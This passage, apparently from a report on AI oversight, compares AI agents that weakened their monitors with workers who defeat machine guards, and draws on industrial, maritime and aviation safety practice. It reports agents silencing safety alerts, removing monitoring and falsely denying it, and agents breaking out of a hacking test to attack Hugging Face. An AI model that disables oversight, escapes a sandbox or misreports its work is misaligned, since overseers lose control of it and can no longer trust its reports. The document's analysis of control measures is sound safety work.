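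Srinivasan and colleagues gave the job either to one agent or to a manager agent with eight programmers, all running on the same model, and repeated each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

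More capable models therefore had larger gaps on this task, but not on the other main task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on the recommender, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer who had tested teams only on the recommender would have thought Mythos Preview was the safest choice for the hospital.

The programmers mostly did their assigned part of the work. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real records, to notice that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem when they did notice. The table gives the average results for all five models. The last column shows the share of each improvement that these three behaviours statistically account for.

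| Change to the team | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 74% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| One agent in charge of safety | 26.4 | 76% |
| Both the specification and the safety lead | 31.8 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The improvement from the group chat could have been due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. The agent in charge of safety had permission to change anybody's code, so it could act on the problems it noticed. The written specification seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious about its own part.

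The experimenters assigned each team's structure at random, so the structure caused the differences in results. They did not control who tested or fixed the program, so the last column does not establish a cause. Another Claude model assessed those behaviours from the records. It had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each judgement with a quotation. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models. The study also treats the single agent's choice as correct, which is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but part of the gap reflects the team's choice to save money, which was also one of its goals.

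Redwood guesses that Anthropic's training errors arose because people failed in the same way, with many teams each building a part and nobody checking the whole. If agents take over that work, a developer cannot assume that a well-behaved model will detect what people missed.

### Agents that weakened their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its own agents had weakened systems that monitor for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents were doing routine programming. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to silence safety alerts. The other removed monitoring while copying an existing design, and falsely denied doing so when the user asked.

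Both agents had considered whether the monitoring should stay. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that one of them first correctly concluded that it should, then reversed its decision. OpenAI did not give either case its highest severity rating, the only one that pages its security team immediately, and nothing stopped the agents automatically. OpenAI's 30-minute rule depends on that page, so it did not apply to either case, even though nobody had dismissed an alarm.

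OpenAI is testing two explanations. The agents may not have understood why monitoring matters, and so treated it like any other software in their way. Or they may tend to evade this kind of monitoring in particular. The company has said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents tried too hard to finish the job, but that it has no satisfying explanation yet.

OpenAI plans to compare pairs of similar tasks, restart agents repeatedly from the same point to see how often they make the same choice, and examine the models' internal activity. For example, it could test an agent on two versions of the same job, one with a safety monitor in the way and the other with an ordinary error logger in the way. If the agent removed each in 20 of 1,000 attempts, carelessness would be a better explanation than evasion. If it removed the monitor 60 times and the logger 20 times, OpenAI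 would have reason to suspect evasion.

The first explanation resembles the usual account of a machine operator who tapes down a door switch to get on with the work. But the switch protects the operator's own hands, whereas the monitor protects other people from the agent, so a closer comparison might be a lorry driver who covers the cab camera because it rattles. The driver may be telling the truth, but an employer would want to know whether the driver also covers cameras that don't rattle.

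The false denial makes the innocent explanation less plausible but does not rule it out. Workers who have broken a rule to finish a job may lie about it afterwards, and an AI model may give a wrong account of its work without trying to hide anything. Two cases are too few to show a pattern. OpenAI says it has also seen several agents start other automated work with monitoring turned off, but it has not said how many tasks its agents completed without doing this.

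OpenAI has since told the AI reviewer that checks its programming agents to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down automated work that lacks an adequate case for how it is monitored. Both measures make sense whether the agents misunderstood the monitoring or tend to evade it. Retraining makes sense only if they misunderstood, because OpenAI can then teach them why monitoring matters. If they tend to evade it, penalising the attempts OpenAI catches could leave it with agents that evade monitoring only in ways it can't detect.

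## Measures that make alarms harder to defeat

OpenAI wants to teach its programming agents why monitoring matters and to block them when they try to disable it. German safety engineers give machine builders similar advice. Ralf Apfeld worked on the first German survey of defeated guards. In KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), he recommends removing the reason to defeat a device, then making defeat difficult, and then detecting any defeat that still occurs. Removing the reason comes first because operators are continually tempted to defeat a guard that blocks their view or slows their work.

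### Removing the reason

DGUV's *Manipulationsanreiz von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (2011) describes a way to score how strongly a machine tempts people to defeat one of its safety devices. Somebody who knows the machine lists every job that people do on it, including rare ones, and answers these questions about each:

1. Does the machine's operating mode allow this job?
2. Can anyone do the job without defeating the device?
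3. What would be better without the device? The form lists eleven possible advantages, such as speed, a clearer view or fewer interruptions, and each scores 0 (none), + (slight) or ++ (clear).

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the incentive is high. Otherwise, a single + or ++ means an incentive is present, and a row of zeros means it is low.

*TRBS 1151* (2015), a German technical rule for workplace equipment from the Ausschuss für Betriebssicherheit, includes a completed form for the guard door of a machine tool. The last column below shows DGUV's scoring applied to this example.

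| Job | Mode allows it? | Possible without defeat? | Advantages of defeat | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start-up | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Program test | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Setting up | No | No | Clearly easier, and the operator sees and hears better | High |
| Machining | Yes | Yes | None | Low |
| Clearing a production fault | Yes | Yes | Clearly easier | Present |
| Changing a tool | Yes | Yes | None | Low |

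The door's overall score is high because the worst of the six jobs sets it. An average would be lower, since operators have no reason to defeat the door in four of the jobs, but an operator who defeats it to set up the machine may leave it defeated for the other jobs. The machine needs a set-up mode, for example one in which it moves only slowly while the door is open. Fault clearing also needs improvement. Where people reach in often, DGUV suggests that a light curtain, which stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam, may suit better than a door.

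DGUV advises buyers to go through the form with the future operators before ordering a machine, which the buyers may keep for 20 or 30 years. The method is now part of the international interlock standard, and DGUV offers it as a free web application called *MaSeM*.

The case for the method is based on reasoning about motives rather than measured results. About a decade after the method appeared, DGUV's second survey still found that safety devices had been defeated on more than a quarter of machines. That doesn't show that the method fails, because many of those machines may be older than the method, and builders of newer ones may not have used it. The evidence for the usual alternative, a firm stand by management, is no better, because it is based on opinion. EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question* reports that two-thirds of those surveyed thought this particularly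 effective.

An AI developer could score its monitors and sandboxes in the same way. ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the attack on Hugging Face, would have scored high, because OpenAI could not measure its agents' full ability with the normal safeguards on. A factory would solve this with a special operating mode that has its own protection. Similarly, a hacking test could run on a network with no route to the internet and with a monitor that stays on. OpenAI has since isolated its sandboxes further and made monitoring compulsory for such tests.

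The German rule also warns against safety devices that stop other people's machines, because colleagues then put pressure on the operator. A monitor that pauses one agent should therefore meet less resistance than one that halts a whole computing cluster.

The agents also had a reason to defeat the sandbox, since many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It also built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce this tendency more than 100-fold. This evidence is stronger than most in the field because OpenAI compared behaviour with and without the protection, although it designed the test around an attack it already understood.

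Reducing false alarms removes another reason to ignore or defeat a device. Staff on a cardiac ward at Boston Medical Center changed their monitors' default settings and cut audible alarms from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, without finding any patient harmed by a missed alarm. This was a before-and-after comparison on one ward, too small to rule out rare harm. Reducing false alarms usually also means missing more real dangers. The second stage of Anthropic's check on its programming agent removed most of the check's false alarms but also made it miss more dangerous actions.

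### Taking the choice away

Seven boiler explosions on American steamboats killed more than 700 people in the eight months before August 1852, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. A boiler's safety valve opens when the steam pressure gets too high, but an engineer who wanted more speed could hold it shut by hanging an extra weight on it. An 1838 law had introduced inspections, but *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (Stein, 1992) describes its rules as "loosely worded".

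The U.S. Congress then passed a stricter act that denied a passenger steamboat its papers until it complied. If inspectors thought safety required it, they could put one of the boat's safety valves completely beyond the crew's control. The engineer could still weigh down the others, but that one would open anyway. A later collection of American shipping law, *Title 52 Steam Vessels*, lists a punishment for obstructing a safety valve.

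Scientific American's *Action against the New Steamboat Law* reported that captains, pilots and engineers had signed a petition saying that most boats were not ready with the lifeboats and extra safety valves required by the new rules. The magazine thought their real aim was repeal. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, describes a dispute over the Evans safety guard, another device that the government introduced under the act, and treats the device as a failure. People who have to work with a compulsory device may resist it, and their resistance is sometimes justified.

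Explosions killed fewer people in the years after the act. But the act also brought boiler tests and licences for engineers and pilots, so nobody can credit the locked valves alone for the decline. Explosions still happened, and in 1865 the Sultana blew up on the Mississippi after a hurried repair to one of its boilers, killing more than 1,100 people.

The nineteenth-century text *On The Prevention Of Accidents From Explosion* describes a fleet whose engineers could raise the safety valve to release steam but could not load it to hold more than the set pressure. An AI company could similarly let any engineer on duty pause a run or make a monitor more sensitive, but require the agreement of someone outside the team to make it less sensitive.

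Britain's railways took a similar step after the Southall crash, in which neither of the express train's two warning and braking systems was working. Regulations made in 1999 required automatic train protection across the network by the start of 2004. In October 1999, before the work was done, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in London and 31 people died. The railways mostly installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. TPWS was cheaper than the system the Southall express had carried on trial, but it could not stop the fastest trains in time.

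The crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove killed 38 people in just over two years. No passenger on the main lines then died in a collision of this kind until October 2024, when a train in Wales slid past its stopping point on slippery rails. This is also a before-and-after comparison, and driver training and signal layouts improved over the same period. But it is more convincing than the steamboat record because TPWS acts directly on the error that caused the earlier crashes.

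Automatic protection can still be disabled, as the crew of the Tangmere did with TPWS when they isolated another device. A safety device should therefore reveal when somebody has defeated it. Apfeld suggests that a machine's control system check whether its signals are plausible. If a door switch signals "closed" all day while operators keep changing the workpiece, somebody has probably fitted a spare actuator. An AI developer could insert harmless imitations of misbehaviour into an agent's records at random times and pause the work if the monitor failed to flag one. This would show whether someone had switched off or disconnected the monitor, but not whether real misbehaviour could evade it.

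### Controlling necessary bypasses

Plants allow staff to bypass safety systems for maintenance under conditions such as a time limit and substitute protection. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in refineries and chemical plants, also broadly calls for a written procedure and a record of each bypass.

The time limit and the substitute matter more than they may seem. Suppose a trip fails 1% of the times it is needed. The table shows its average failure rate over a year if somebody also bypasses it.

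| Bypass during the year | No substitute | Substitute that works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 8 hours | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| A month | 9.3% | 1.8% |

Bypassing a safety trip for eight hours hardly changes the risk. If someone forgets to end the bypass and it lasts a month, the plant is nine times as likely to be unprotected when it needs the trip, but a good substitute for the trip prevents most of the damage.

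These figures explain why the controls should work but don't show that they do. A permit also has to reach the person who needs it. In July 1988, on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, the day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. When the other pump failed that night, the crew, under pressure to keep the platform's power on, started the first pump without knowing that its valve was missing. The public inquiry concluded that this probably caused the leak that led to the disaster, in which 167 people died. The platform had a permit system, but staff did not follow it properly, and the permit for the valve was not kept with the permit for the pump.

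Software makes some of this easier. A setting that turns off an AI monitor can expire automatically after eight hours, and the system can block a test from starting unless the substitute protection is running. When Anthropic mistakenly turned off its contractors' bioweapon filters, a time limit would have limited the damage, and a log of active bypasses might have revealed the mistake sooner.

Somebody also has to read the log. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025) recommends that service staff who find a defeated guard tell the manufacturer's designers, who can then improve the next machine. At an AI company, the team that built a monitor should hear about every bypass, because repeated requests to bypass it for the same job suggest that the monitor needs changing.

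### Deciding who may restart

The German rule requires a firm that finds a defeated guard to take the machine out of use and repeat the risk assessment before restarting it. This prevents the firm from simply resetting the guard and resuming work. But the employer who wants the machine back in use is also responsible for the new assessment.

Nuclear regulation separates the two roles more clearly. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The plant's owner could not restart the reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission agreed, which took two years.

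Yet the same regulator had earlier agreed to a delay. Its staff had wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of 2001, but accepted a date the following February. The commission's inspector general concluded that the staff made this decision largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown. An outside authority loses less from a stop than the operator does, but it may still give weight to the operator's losses.

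This case shows that an outside body can keep a plant shut for a long time at great expense to the owner, which few internal safety teams could do. One case cannot show that giving a separate body authority over restarts prevents accidents.

Since the July 2026 restart, OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. In its August blog post, OpenAI does not say whether the person who approves a restart must be independent of the team that wants one. That person would also need to see earlier warnings, some of which had not reached the leaders who handled the July repair.

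A useful restart rule would require evidence as well as a signature. It could require the team to explain the cause, reproduce it if possible, and show that the repair stops it. A team that could not find the cause could restart only with added protection that did not depend on knowing it.

### Protecting people who stop work or report danger

Many oil, construction and energy companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon had this right, but nobody used it in time, partly because the crew had misread a pressure test and thought the well was sealed. The right to stop helps only if somebody recognises the danger and believes the company will accept the delay. OpenAI's on-call staff also saw the warning on 27 June but advised against stopping.

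Aviation has a better-tested way of collecting warnings. On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of landing instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed, who flew for another airline.

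The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA, rather than the aviation regulator, runs it and removes names from the reports before sharing them. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. People are willing to use the system, which has received more than two million reports. It is hard to tell how many crashes it has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved over those decades.

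AI companies have no equivalent shared system, though some recent laws protect staff and require companies to report incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns.

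SB 53's protection leaves out many engineers who might notice something odd, and the disclosures it lists do not include telling an outside evaluator such as METR. Researchers who helped METR investigate could not assume that the law covered them.

The law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it defines involve people getting hurt, but a developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody and were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could dispute whether the break-in met the definition. A near miss may not count as an incident, even though it is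 usually the least harmful warning a company will get.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and asks companies not to retaliate against workers who share information about serious risks.

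The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out a gap in the act. The reporting duty begins when a developer places a model on the market, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. The law might still cover part of the incident, because OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol copied some of the private data. Developers should have to report a break-in to the regulator even when no released model is involved, because they are most likely to see a new danger first in a model they have not released.

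It is too early to know whether either law has changed what AI companies do when an alarm goes off. A rise in reports would not be enough to tell, since it could come from more incidents or from more honest reporting.

### Automatic stops can do harm

An emergency shutdown probably helped to destroy the Chernobyl reactor, and a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. An AI agent could also do damage if a monitor stopped it halfway through moving a hospital's records from one system to another. So designers have to decide in advance how to stop an agent safely. The agent might lose its internet access at once but finish or undo its current step under a person's supervision.

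False alarms also make automatic stops expensive. The monitor in the earlier example flagged 2,093 of 100,000 training runs, but only 95 of the flagged runs were dangerous. If it paused every run it flagged, at $20,000 per pause, the pauses would cost about $42 million, or roughly $440,000 for each dangerous run caught. That would be worthwhile if each dangerous run did $10 million of harm, but not if it did $100,000. Developers can make pauses cheaper, for example by saving a run's progress often so that engineers can resume it without losing much work.

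The automatic pause prevents a hurried engineer from dismissing a flag, but it does nothing about misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag.

### Strict rules can encourage people to hide things

An operator who expects to be fired for taping a safety switch will remove the tape before an inspection and put it back afterwards. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) therefore advises firms to restore the guard immediately and then ask the people involved why somebody defeated it, without looking for someone to blame. It also recommends repeated spot checks, because a firm cannot otherwise tell whether its remedy has worked.

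But DGUV does not want managers to escape punishment. It describes a fatal accident at a glass-grinding machine after somebody dismantled the light barrier. A court gave the company's management a prison sentence and a fine for tolerating the dismantling, and people in maintenance and production management also had to pay fines.

Leniency and punishment can work together if they apply to different conduct. Aviation protects pilots who promptly report an honest mistake, but not those who commit crimes. An AI company could likewise promise not to punish engineers who report having bypassed a monitor, while disciplining engineers who conceal a bypass and managers who order one. The effect on concealment would be hard to measure, since successful concealment leaves no record.

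### One company's stop does not bind its rivals

OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities soon. If they do, a developer that stops may fall behind its competitors without making the world much safer from that kind of model. Similarly, a steamboat captain who didn't tamper with the safety valve could lose passengers to a faster boat, until the 1852 act applied the same rules to rival boats.

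No worldwide law requires an outside official to approve the restart of an AI training run. California and the EU mostly require developers to assess risks, protect staff and report incidents, and neither gives outside officials routine power to approve restarts. A developer could also move some work out of a strict regulator's reach more easily than a steamboat owner whose business depended on the Mississippi.

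The objection is much weaker when the danger comes from the developer's own training or tests. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had kept them contained, the attack would not have happened, regardless of what its competitors were doing.
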